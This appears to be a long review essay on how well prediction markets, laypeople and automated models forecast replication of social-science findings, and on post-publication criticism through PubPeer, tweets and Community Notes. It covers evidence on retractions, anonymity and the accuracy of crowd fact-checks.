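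The descriptions given to forecasters also mattered. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022), Wang, Lei and colleagues paid 405 online workers to read the abstracts and methods of 89 psychology papers, without the results, and collected about fifty forecasts for each paper. The workers took the task seriously, correctly reporting the study's number of participants in 92% of their answers. But their average forecast was above 50% for every paper, while only 40% of the papers replicated. The papers they rated more likely to replicate did so slightly less often, if anything. Averaging the forecasts did not help, because the individual forecasts contained almost no information about which papers would replicate.

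Experience in evaluating research may do little to improve forecasts of replication. Marcoci and colleagues, in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), ran the IDEA protocol with 98 people who had experience of evaluating social science and 88 beginners, on 100 claims from early in the pandemic. Independent researchers then ran 29 replications large enough to be informative, and 19 succeeded. Beginners were right on 69% of the claims tested and experienced participants on 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Beginners also changed their estimates more after discussion.

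Neither group did much better than if they had predicted that every claim would succeed, which would have been right for 66% of them. The forecasts were only weakly correlated with the outcomes, and with 29 claims the true correlations could have been zero. The experienced participants knew about research methods in general but not necessarily about the preprints' subjects, so the experiment does not show whether specialists would have done better.

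### Using prices to choose what to replicate

Replications are expensive, so a forecast is useful if it helps researchers decide which studies to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a market to make that choice. They gave 162 social scientists 100 tokens each, worth $50, to trade on 41 online experiments from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team promised to replicate the twelve studies with the highest final prices, the twelve with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other seventeen.

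A contract paid out only if someone ran the replication, so without the random pair, traders would have ignored any study that looked unlikely to end up at either extreme. To make up for a study's low chance of selection, the team scaled up payouts in inverse proportion to that chance, which meant multiplying them by 8.5 for the random pair.

Ten of the twelve highest-priced studies replicated (83%), as did four of the twelve lowest-priced (33%). The 26 studies that the team repeated had an average price of 0.585 and 54% of them replicated, so these traders were only slightly too optimistic. The percentages are rough because each group had only twelve studies, and the true rate for the low-priced group could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. The contrast also makes the market look slightly more accurate than it is, because the team mostly left out studies priced near the middle, where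 forecasting is hardest. Funders could still use prices to set priorities, starting with low-priced studies to find weak claims or with those near 0.5 to settle open questions.

### SCORE

The largest test came from SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and coordinated by the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit. Its results appeared in April 2026. The teams drew claims from 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals, and completed replications for 164 of the papers. Tyner and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), report that 49% replicated by the usual standard. The typical effect was less than half as large as in the original study.

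Before most of these results existed, two teams forecast whether claims from 3,000 of the papers would replicate. Replication Markets ran surveys and markets open to outsiders. The team expected 500 forecasters and offered more than $100,000 in prizes, according to its public invitation, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). The repliCATS team used the IDEA protocol.

Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, scored prediction markets and discussion groups against 37 replications. The markets had a median accuracy of 73% and the groups 68%, a difference of about two findings. These medians cover several ways of turning the raw judgements into forecasts, with accuracy ranging from 68% to 76% for the markets and from 59% to 78% for the groups. The two methods ranked the claims equally well. For a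 claim that replicated and one that did not, each picked at random, both methods would have given the replicated claim the higher chance 76% of the time.

Headlines about SCORE may give higher figures. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% and 78% "by best performing metric", which are the tops of the two ranges. If a team tries many formulas and reports the best one, the result partly reflects luck, and the same formula will probably do worse on the next set of claims. Even the median of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, because it is based on so few replications.

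Three other SCORE teams built automated forecasters, one of which used trading bots in an artificial market. None was consistently effective, though earlier studies of machine forecasts had been encouraging.

### Machines try again

In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a competition open to anyone. Teams received the outcomes of past replications to train their models, then had to estimate the probability that each of a new set of claims would replicate.

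In the first round, ten teams forecast 132 claims, and none had a Brier score below 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every time. In the second round, after the organisers had released the first round's outcomes, the best model from each of the 15 teams scored below 0.25 on 130 claims. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. About 78% of the claims that the models rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

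Results were worse in the third round. The claims came from research on health behaviour instead of from SCORE, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25 on the 41 claims with results, according to the Center for Open Science's *predicting replicability challenge round 3 results*. The models still ranked claims usefully, with 61% of the top fifth replicating and 29% of the bottom fifth. But they overestimated the chance that the highest-ranked claims would replicate. One likely reason is that only 46% of claims replicated, down from 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds. Six of the teams were also new, and 41 claims is a small sample.

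Before the third round, the Center for Open Science wrote that automated forecasting could help with the growing load of papers only if models consistently scored below 0.20. People have not reliably met that standard either, with markets scoring 0.192 on the pooled 103 findings and 0.22 on the Hong Kong replications.

### Whether a p-value would do as well

Schimmack argues that these forecasts don't require a crowd. In *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), he compares the markets' forecasts for the 103 pooled findings with a simple rule, which predicts that a finding will replicate if its original p-value was below 0.005 and fail otherwise. The markets were right on 75 findings and the rule on 74. The rule takes seconds to apply, and researchers can use it on thousands of papers at once.

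The rule works because a study that only just reaches significance has usually been helped by chance. When many studies look for small effects with small samples, most do not reach significance, and those that do tend to be the ones where chance pushed the result upwards. On average, chance does not push the result of a new sample upwards. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has only a 10% to 25% chance of reaching significance again in a replication of the same size, depending on the field.

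Vu and Faridani also provide better evidence for the objection than Schimmack's rule does. They estimated how large a field's true effects tend to be from its published test results, then combined that estimate with each finding's p-value and the size of the planned replication to calculate the finding's chance of replicating. On 70 findings, their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.216, against 0.220 for the markets. Their method did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better on social science in *Nature* and *Science* (0.190 against 0.217), and the two tied in psychology.

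Schimmack's own analysis provides part of a good reply to this criticism of the markets. He put the market forecast and the rule that findings with p-values below 0.005 will replicate into one statistical model, and found that each added information. Among findings on the same side of the 0.005 threshold, the odds of replication were about 12 times higher when the market forecast success. Among findings with the same market forecast, the odds were about 4 times higher when the p-value was below 0.005. The markets' forecasts of failure were correct 90% of the time, compared with 72% for the rule, but the rule forecast failure more often and so caught more of the failures.

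If crowd forecasts and statistical measures draw on different information, combining them should help. In social psychology, 59% of the findings that markets expected to replicate did so. When Schimmack counted only those that a related statistical index also favoured, the figure rose to 74%, but that was only 14 of 19 findings. A commenter on Schimmack's earlier post, apparently a member of the Replication Markets team, was less hopeful. That project had set its opening prices from p-values, and early results suggested that those prices were doing at least as well as the final ones. The commenter added that crowds, p-values and simple text-analysis programs all reached about 70%, and that no combination had yet beaten them.

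The objection leaves the crowd with a modest advantage. Part of these markets' apparent collective wisdom comes from people reading the p-value, as Hoogeveen's results for laypeople also suggest. Someone with thousands of papers to sort should start with the p-values, and a market may then be worth its cost for the few claims that matter most. The rule would become less useful if authors knew that readers relied on it, because they would have a reason to run more analyses until one gave a p-value below 0.005.

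The p-values also reflect poorly on journals. Referees could see them, yet 54 of the 103 published findings had p-values above 0.005, and only about 28% of those replicated.

### What the forecasts imply about journal review

These tests do not show that crowds judge findings better than referees, even though only about half of the papers replicated. Except for the COVID-19 preprints, every claim came from a paper that had passed review, so acceptance could not distinguish good claims from bad ones, however well referees had done their job.

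Nobody knows how often the rejected papers would have replicated. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 300 of which report findings that would replicate, and accepts 200, including 100 of the 300. Half of its published findings would replicate, compared with a quarter of the rejected ones. If another journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 500 of which report findings that would replicate, and accepts 200 at random, about half of its published findings would replicate too. Replicating only published papers therefore can't show whether a journal's reviewers favored findings that would replicate.

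Of the preprints, which had not been through journal review, 66% replicated, compared with 49% of the SCORE papers. This difference does not show whether journal review helps identify findings that will replicate, because the preprints covered different questions, often with large surveys, and researchers chose which ones to repeat according to their own expertise and availability. A fair test would follow both accepted and rejected manuscripts from the same journals and replicate a random sample of each. It would also ask referees how likely each result is to replicate, since a referee who recommends publication may still doubt that it would.

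The forecasters in the early markets were researchers, mostly recruited through academic mailing lists, blogs and social media, and journals ask similar people to review. The markets are therefore evidence for pooling the judgements of many experts. The case for opening the question to everyone rests on more limited and mixed results for laypeople and beginners. Forecasters also had advantages that referees don't, such as the detailed replication plan and payment for correct forecasts.

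Forecasts have been less accurate outside direct replications in social science. Marcoci and colleagues describe a study in which experts forecast 22 tests of whether established theories held in new settings, and both markets and surveys were right only half the time. In another study, experts on cancer research judged whether five mouse experiments would produce a significant effect again. None did, and the experts were right in 30% of cases. Five experiments are far too few to show how well biologists forecast in general, but they are a reason not to assume the 73% figure applies to medicine.

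The replication results that forecasters try to predict are uncertain. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of a successful replication to the SCORE results, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found by simulation that one original study and one replication of typical size often do not contain enough information to reach a firm conclusion. This uncertainty probably makes forecasters look less accurate than they are. If one replication in ten produced the wrong result at random, a forecaster who was right about 79% of the underlying effects would appear to be right about 73% of the time.

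A replication forecast also covers only one way a paper can be wrong. SCORE separately tested whether the original data and analysis gave the published result and whether other reasonable analyses agreed with it, and the Center for Open Science reports that the different measures were only weakly related. A low market price is a reason to doubt a finding, but readers and the author can't tell from it where the fault is, so someone still has to look for it.

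## What open criticism of published papers has caught

Readers can report faults in published papers on PubPeer, a website that scientists launched anonymously in October 2012. According to Yandell's *Concerns Raised Online Linger*, the founders wanted open discussion of research and were surprised by how many posts reported serious problems. By November 2026 the site had more than half a million comments.

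### How PubPeer works

PubPeer users can comment on any publication that has a standard identifier, such as a DOI. They can sign their comments or use a pseudonym that the site picks at random from the names of plants, animals and microorganisms. Boris Barbour, one of the founders, told The Journalist's Resource, a website for reporters, that "maybe 90%" of comments are anonymous. The site stopped recording commenters' internet addresses after winning a court fight over anonymity, so that it would have nothing to hand over if someone sued again, according to Science Integrity Digest's *PubPeer a website to comment on scientific papers* (2019).

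PubPeer's moderators read comments from anonymous users and new pseudonymous accounts before they appear, which can take up to a week. According to the site's *Frequently asked questions*, the moderators mainly check that a criticism relies on facts any reader can verify. They reject obvious mistakes but do not otherwise judge whether the criticism is right. A user may point out that two images look identical, but may not allege fraud or repeat what a friend in the laboratory said.

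This rule suits a search for faults, but it excludes a good deal of evidence. PubPeer admits that its site is not very suitable for whistleblowers, who often rely on what they saw at work.

PubPeer emails the authors when someone comments on their paper, and they can reply from an account linked to their institution. Dubois, Guaspare and Maddi, in *Post-Publication Critique as Public Accountability for Science*, collected 8,121 first replies that authors posted from 2013 to 2025. The replies ranged from flat denial to detailed answers. Comments normally stay online even if the author answers them convincingly.

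Journals don't have to respond to public criticism of their papers. PubPeer offers publishers a dashboard for following comments on their papers, but many complaints reach an editor only because the commenter also writes to the journal.

### Comparing pictures and checking sums

Most commenters look for a narrow range of faults. *Classification and analysis of PubPeer comments* (Ortega, 2022) sorted 39,985 posts and found that more than two thirds reported some kind of misconduct, mainly manipulated images. Many of these images show blots, whose dark bands indicate how much of a protein each sample contains. The same band or background pattern presented as evidence from two different experiments suggests copying.

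Sleuths (people who search published papers for errors or fraud) find such copies by comparing images side by side, sometimes after flipping, rotating or enlarging them. Programs such as ImageTwin and Proofig now automate much of this. PubPeer asks commenters to mark the matching areas and, if they claim that an author flipped an image, to flip it themselves and post the result. The site also warns about innocent explanations. For example, several panels may legitimately share one control blot, and image compression leaves blocky patterns that can look like copying.

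Arithmetic can also expose errors. Suppose a paper reports that 23 people rated a product in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and gave it an average of 3.46. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 79 gives an average of 3.43, and a total of 80 gives 3.48. No set of 23 whole-number ratings has an average of 3.46, so at least one of the reported numbers is wrong.

The mistake may be in the reported number of participants rather than the average, because 24 people whose answers total 83 would average 3.46. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised this check and called it the GRIM test. It works only for small groups, because with a hundred people or more every average with two decimal places is possible.

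A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics printed beside them. An account named after it posted automatic comments on PubPeer about thousands of papers, according to Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023) in *Cómo tratan las revistas los artículos con problemas*. Sleuths also search for "tortured phrases", the odd synonyms that appear when someone rewords text to fool plagiarism software. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* cites a paper that had "savvy lattices" in place of "smart grids".

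Referees could do all of these checks with the manuscript alone, but the checks take patience and some training, and a referee with two hours usually spends that time on the argument. The checks also don't show whether a paper's conclusion is true. A careful fraudster who invents numbers that add up, or photographs real blots of the wrong samples, will pass them all.

### How many retractions followed a comment

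In November 2026 PubPeer published its own figures for the first time. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports that 20,784 papers had PubPeer comments before journals retracted them, with the first comment appearing a median of 10 months before retraction. These papers were about 35% of the 59,843 that journals had retracted since PubPeer's launch. Another 12,000 papers had comments before a correction.

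The 35% counts any earlier comment, so it probably includes some that had nothing to do with the eventual retraction. On the other hand, the total includes many papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated articles, and publishers often retract these papers in large batches.

In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, Dorothy Bishop, a British psychologist who blogs as deevybee (2026), examined the 800 articles with at least 100 citations that journals retracted between 2021 and 2025. She checked whether the first PubPeer comment on each came before its retraction. She expected to find earlier comments on 10% to 20% of the articles and found them on 58%.

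Highly cited papers have more readers with a reason to check them. The lower figure for all retractions fits the worry that public scrutiny misses obscure work.

Referees had already approved these papers, so PubPeer's record shows that readers using public information can find many of the faults that referees miss.

### A few people do much of the work

In Bishop's sample, the ten most prolific commenters were each the first to comment on between 9 and 50 papers. Together they were first on 27% of the 800 withdrawn papers, nearly half of those on which anyone had commented in time. The true concentration may be higher, because some users take a new pseudonym for every post and Bishop could count only those with stable names. Ortega also found "super commenters" who review publications systematically on the site.

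PubPeer's success is therefore evidence that having a few skilled people search for errors works. Nobody averages the comments or counts votes, and one sleuth can add more than a crowd of casual readers. If fifty readers each have a 0.5% chance of noticing a copied image, the chance that at least one does is 22%. Adding one sleuth with a 70% chance raises it to 77%. Without the sleuth, it would take about 240 more ordinary readers to reach 77%.

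A journal could therefore get much of the benefit by hiring such people, and some publishers now employ integrity staff who do similar work. But sleuths came forward without an editor having to find them, and they can examine papers that a publisher would rather leave alone. Relying on so few people has a weakness, because their interests determine what gets checked. Health and life sciences draw the most comments, partly because their papers contain many images. The same sleuths have much less to check when a flawed argument appears in a field without images or small samples.

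Researchers have struggled to find out what authors think of this scrutiny. One group wrote to nearly 100,000 authors, of whom more than 10,000 had comments on their own papers and nearly 85,000 had cited a paper with comments. Less than 1% replied, according to Retraction Watch. With so few replies, a small difference in willingness to answer can distort the result. For example, if 10% of authors resent PubPeer, and 3% of them reply compared with 0.5% of the others, the resentful authors will supply 40% of the replies.

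### What journals do with a complaint

Most papers that draw a serious complaint receive no correction, retraction or other notice. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós used keywords to classify the comments on 17,244 papers, and found that journals had published a notice for only 21.5% of the papers whose reported problems seemed to deserve one. The share was 34% for papers published in 2019. The classification assumes the comments are correct, so some of the papers without notices may have had nothing wrong with them. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós also cite studies of papers in which official investigators had established misconduct. Journals published notices for 73% to 90% of those papers.

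A retraction that follows a comment may have had another cause, such as a university inquiry already under way. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (Brookes, 2014) provides some of the best evidence on whether public criticism itself leads to retractions. Paul Brookes, a biologist at the University of Rochester, anonymously ran a blog about suspicious data in 2012 and posted complaints about 274 papers. In January 2013 legal threats forced him to close it, leaving complaints about another 223 papers unpublished. The people who sent in the complaints had also written to the journals and universities, so editors had heard about both groups of papers, but only the first group had been criticised on the blog.

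| | Discussed in public | Kept private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 274 | 223 |
| Retracted | 16 (5.8%) | 2 (0.9%) |
| Corrected | 47 (17.2%) | 5 (2.2%) |
| Laboratories with any paper corrected or retracted | 28 of 75 | 6 of 62 |

Publicity seems to have made journals much more likely to act. But the private complaints mostly came in later, so journals had less time to deal with them before Brookes stopped counting in December 2013, and they concerned papers that were almost three years older on average. Brookes also could not confirm that every journal had received the complaint. These differences might explain some of the sevenfold gap, but probably not all of it.

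*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found image problems in 243 papers about bleeding around the brain. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the papers and retracted 19, and 62 of those 74 actions resulted from the study's findings. Most of the papers still had no notice of any kind.

The other evidence on causes is weaker. *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* reports that journals with more facilities for reader comments retract more papers. This could be because comments expose bad papers or because editors who welcome comments are more willing to retract.

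Journals can also take years to act. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud* (2025) lists a warning that *Nature* attached to a paper nearly nine years after a sleuth reported a duplicated image, and a retraction in another journal twelve years after sleuths raised concerns. PubPeer's median of 10 months leaves out complaints that are still waiting, so it makes journals look faster than they are.

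Bishop thinks a publisher could do better at almost no cost, by having one employee spend about 40 minutes a day reading new posts.

### Critical tweets and rare events

Social media have many more users than PubPeer, and some of them criticise papers too. In *Can social media provide early warning of retraction?*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) began with 2,387 papers published in 2019 and later retracted. Only 712 had drawn any original tweet before retraction. The team matched retracted papers with others from the same journals that had received similar numbers of tweets, and two team members read all 7,188 tweets in the final sample.

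In one study, about 8.3% of 604 retracted papers had received at least one critical tweet before retraction, compared with about 1.5% of 668 other papers, a ratio of about five and a half. To judge how likely a paper with a critical tweet is to be retracted, an editor would also need to know how common retraction is.

Suppose that one paper in 500 is retracted. Of 100,000 papers, 200 would be retracted, and about 17 of those (8.3%) would draw a critical tweet. About 1,497 of the other 99,800 (1.5%) would also draw one. Of the 1,514 papers with critical tweets, 17 would be retracted, or 1.1%, compared with 0.2% of all papers. An editor would have to look at about ninety papers with critical tweets for each one that is going to be retracted.

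*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi, which retracted thousands of papers after paper mills had exploited its journals. Because these base rates differ so much, the same critical tweet implies a much higher chance of retraction for a Hindawi paper than for an Elsevier one.

| Share of papers retracted | Chance of retraction after a critical tweet |
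| --- | --- |
| 4 in 10,000 (Elsevier) | 0.2% |
| 20 in 10,000 (1 in 500) | 1.1% |
| 320 in 10,000 (Hindawi) | 15% |

Several critical tweets are a stronger sign of retraction. Of the retracted papers, 1.0% received ten or more, compared with 0.1% of the others, but these percentages represent roughly six papers and one paper.

It is also hard to say what counts as criticism. At least one of the two readers marked 403 tweets as critical, but both marked only 178 of them. The three language models the team tried did worse. At best, about half of the tweets they marked as critical were critical in the team's final judgement, because the models often mistook a complaint about news coverage for one about the paper. The team also counted sarcasm and mockery as criticism. These may reveal a reader's suspicion, but they give an editor nothing to check, so they are far less useful than a PubPeer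 comment with two marked-up images.

Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, had found a similar pattern in a larger sample. They matched each retracted paper with up to five others by journal, year, number of authors and the authors' citations. In the six months after publication, the later retracted papers received more mentions on social media, on blogs and in the news than the matched papers. A larger fraction of the tweets about them was critical, most clearly after five or six months.

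The retracted papers still received more tweets after Peng and colleagues excluded critical tweets, so criticism was not the main reason for the extra attention. Striking claims may attract more readers and also be more likely to be wrong. Attention may also lead to retraction, because someone is more likely to check a widely read paper, while an equally bad paper that nobody reads stays in the literature. In either case, most discussion of the papers' findings was over by the time journals retracted them, and later discussion was mainly about the retraction.

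### Papers that nobody discusses

Open comment fails most often because nobody comments. In 2006 *Nature* ran a four-month trial in which authors could post their manuscripts for public comment while referees reviewed them in the usual way. Only 71 of the 1,369 eligible papers, about 5%, were posted. Of those, 33 received no comments. The other 38 received 92 technical comments, more than half of them on just eight papers. *Nature*'s editors found the comments of little use in making decisions and did not continue the experiment.

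Posting preprints has become normal, but commenting on them publicly has not. On bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, at most about one preprint in ten has a comment on the site. In one survey, about half of preprint authors had received feedback, but more than half of that feedback was private, so it could help improve the paper but couldn't warn other readers.

The chemistry journal *Synlett* had more success with an invited crowd. Its editor, Benjamin List, reported in 2017 that the journal had recruited more than a hundred referees and given them access to manuscripts on a private online forum, where they had 72 hours to comment anonymously and could respond to one another. List found that the crowd was much faster than ordinary referees and that its comments, taken together, were at least as thorough. However, he was judging a small trial of his own idea, and the manuscripts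 had no planted errors by which to measure how many the crowd caught. Unlike in *Nature*'s trial, someone had chosen the readers, asked them to look at a particular paper and set a deadline, and these differences probably matter. Heesen and Bright suggest a similar arrangement for preprints, in which an editor makes sure that each has some readers.

Requiring signatures also discourages comment. The US National Institutes of Health ran a comment service called PubMed Commons on its database of biomedical papers. *PubPeer should be merged into Pubmed (at some time point)* recounts that the service accepted only signed comments from people with papers in the database, and that it closed in 2018, after more than four years, for lack of interest. PubPeer covered much of the same literature and kept growing. The two sites differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that anonymity was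 the reason.

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) asked machine-learning researchers how comfortable they were commenting on papers as outsiders. When comments had to be signed, 40% withheld them entirely and another 15% commented despite discomfort. Among the 58 formal journal replies examined in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, however, only one was unsigned. But such replies are rare, and 18 of the 58 appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

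### Accusations without a name

Many scientists dislike anonymous criticism. Akst's *Debating the Value of Anonymity* reports that Michael Blatt, who edited the journal *Plant Physiology*, argued in 2015 that anonymity prevents any real exchange with the author and lets commenters publicly attack people without being accountable. Scientists could also use anonymity to damage a rival, and some of the machine-learning researchers feared that authors would praise their own papers under false names.

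PubPeer defends anonymous comments because readers can check them, so the critic's identity and motives don't matter. This is right for a duplicated image or an impossible average. It is less convincing when a criticism depends on judgement, such as whether a model suits the data, because readers outside the field then want to know whether the critic understands the subject. Anonymous comments work best for faults that readers can check themselves, which are the most common kind on PubPeer.

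Critics also have good reasons to hide their names. Brookes found fabricated data while refereeing a paper, which another journal later published. That journal's editor would not pursue the matter unless Brookes agreed to be named as the accuser. Brookes refused, because the paper's lead author sat on a panel that reviewed his grant applications. Even sleuths who write privately to a journal can be exposed. In 2026 a kidney-medicine journal published an email from a paper's authors that named, without her permission, the woman who had reported errors in the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A journal named a sleuth in a correction* (2026). The publisher called it an administrative error. Other publishers now let sleuths choose whether to be credited in retraction notices.

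The more serious objection is that some accusations are false. Thomas Südhof, a Stanford neuroscientist who shared a Nobel prize in 2013, has answered his critics on PubPeer at length on the website of the Südhof Lab (2025). By the laboratory's count, 21 of its 674 papers contained errors, most of them trivial, another seven contained errors by collaborators, and commenters had wrongly flagged more than thirty. The laboratory acknowledges that PubPeer helped it find real mistakes, mostly images pasted twice. But it argues that none of these affected a paper's conclusions, that software wrongly flags digital artefacts as manipulation, and that the accusations have driven several junior scientists out of research.

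The laboratory is assessing criticism of its own work, and sleuths dispute its account. If its count is roughly right, about half of the flags were wrong. That would be a poor error rate for a system that makes decisions, but a tolerable one for a system that tells people where to look. Charles Piller, a journalist who has used PubPeer in investigations, described it to The Journalist's Resource as "more of a tip sheet than an authoritative source".

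Other estimates of accuracy measure different things. Bishop read 345 comments about papers from British universities and found that all of them followed PubPeer's rules, though a comment that follows the rules can still be mistaken. For *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, Wager and Veitch had two people classify every comment on papers in three leading medical journals. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós report that only 9% of these comments called for a response from the journal. The other 91% were not necessarily wrong, since PubPeer also accepts praise, questions and minor corrections.

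Bishop also argues that retractions show the sleuths are usually right, because publishers fear lawsuits and embarrassment and don't retract papers lightly. This argument is fair for most cases but weaker for old papers, which a journal may retract because the authors no longer have the original images and can't answer the complaint. The Südhof Lab had the original blots for one disputed paper and says the blots cleared it. An honest author who had thrown them away couldn't have defended the paper that way.

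PubPeer deals with mistaken comments by letting authors reply underneath them. That is enough for someone who reads the whole discussion. But PubPeer's browser extensions highlight any paper with comments wherever it appears online, including in search results, and the highlight remains after the author has replied.

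## Crowd-written corrections to health and science claims

Most people see scientific claims in headlines and social media posts, not in journals. The experts who check these claims are usually professional fact-checkers, who research a claim and publish a verdict. There are few of them, and their verdicts often come late. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median professional fact-check came out four days after the false story appeared.

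### Laypeople and fact-checkers on the same articles

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether groups of laypeople could do some of the work of fact-checking. The team used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out because they were widely shared, likely to be misleading, or about politics or health. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Separately, 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, and half of them also saw who had published the article. The team then averaged the ratings of groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

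The three fact-checkers chose the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49% of the articles, and three different verdicts for 9%. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy scores was 0.62. This disagreement limits how well a crowd can do, because its ratings are judged only against the fact-checkers' scores, and a fact-checker may be wrong when the crowd disagrees with them.

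The fact-checkers' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with one another. Among people who saw the publisher's name, the average rating of just eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly different from 0.62. Without the publisher's name, it took twelve people to get that close. With 22 people who saw the name, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' correlation with one another.

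The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is more reliable than any one of them. If each fact-checker's score is the truth plus an independent error, a fourth fact-checker's scores would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the other three, and perfectly accurate scores would have a correlation of about 0.91. By that standard, a crowd of 22 laypeople does a little worse than a fourth fact-checker. Still, the laypeople's ratings took 36 seconds each on average, and ten ratings cost about 90 cents.

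Individuals often misjudged headlines, so the accuracy came from averaging their judgements. Keeping only the half of the participants who knew more about politics, or the half who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking, did not significantly improve a crowd of 26. However, these groups reached the fact-checkers' level of agreement with about half as many people. The crowd did worst on the articles that divided the fact-checkers.

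The researchers randomly assigned these participants articles to rate. On a real platform, volunteers choose what to rate, and Allen and colleagues warn that this could make the system more vulnerable to coordinated attacks.

### How a note reaches the public

Community Notes is the largest system in which volunteers choose which posts to correct. X, then called Twitter, started it as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. A volunteer who sees a misleading post writes a short note explaining what is wrong, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A program recalculates every note's score about once an hour, and X displays the note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other have found it helpful. A note's status becomes fixed after two weeks. Notes with too few ratings, or with support from only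 one side, keep the label "needs more ratings", and the public never sees them. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar rule for displaying notes on its platforms.

The system combines search and pooling. Only one volunteer needs to spot the error and find the source, and then ratings from many volunteers determine whether anyone else sees the correction.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the scoring model. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

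rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates all of these numbers together by finding the values that best fit millions of past ratings, without asking anyone to declare a viewpoint. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways therefore end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. In practice, a negative viewpoint corresponds roughly to the political left and a positive one to the right. To appear, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

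Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and 90 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 10 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) rate two notes.

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Displayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note liked by one side | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.3 | No |
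| Note liked by both sides | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for people on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for people on the right, which matches their ratings. Because the model attributes much of the note's support to shared politics, the note's helpfulness score is too low for it to appear. An earlier version of the system, which recommended notes when at least 84% of ratings were helpful, would have recommended the one-sided note and rejected the other.

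The real model also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. Laprevotte calculates that it treats each note as if about nine people had already scored its helpfulness at zero. The note liked by both sides would therefore need about 36 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note that 90% of each side found helpful would need about 12.

### Accuracy on health claims

The best-known check of accuracy is a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, cite it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The 97% rate is high, but health agencies have published a great deal about vaccines, so a volunteer can easily find a reliable page to link to.

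Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Crowd*, used an AI model to judge whether 634 health notes that raters had found helpful linked to relevant sources and represented them faithfully. About 89% of the notes passed the relevance check, and 75% passed both. One note answered a false claim that the American Heart Association had warned of heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. It linked to a page about heart disease that did not mention vaccines. Two human experts reviewed 89 notes that cited relevant sources but misrepresented them, and found unsupported claims, misreadings and overgeneralisations.

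A note can be true and still cite a source that does not support it, so the 75% and the 97% do not contradict each other. Misreading a source can also introduce a new error. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a post blamed vaccines for a rise in cancer, and a volunteer's note said that cancer rates had fallen since the pandemic began. The cited study had found only a drop in diagnoses after the pandemic disrupted health care.

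Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. This is a reasonable guess from the failed notes, but they did not vary the writing style to see whether ratings changed. Raters may instead be judging notes without opening the links. In either case, agreement between left-leaning and right-leaning raters gives little protection, because both groups can believe a plausible misreading of a medical study, and adding raters does little to correct an error they share.

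### Delay and missing notes

Wu and colleagues also measured how long corrections took, using 30,791 English-language health notes written up to August 2025. The median time was 10.4 hours from a post to its first note and another 7.2 hours from that note to its first verdict, or 17.6 hours in all. About 88% of the notes never received a verdict.

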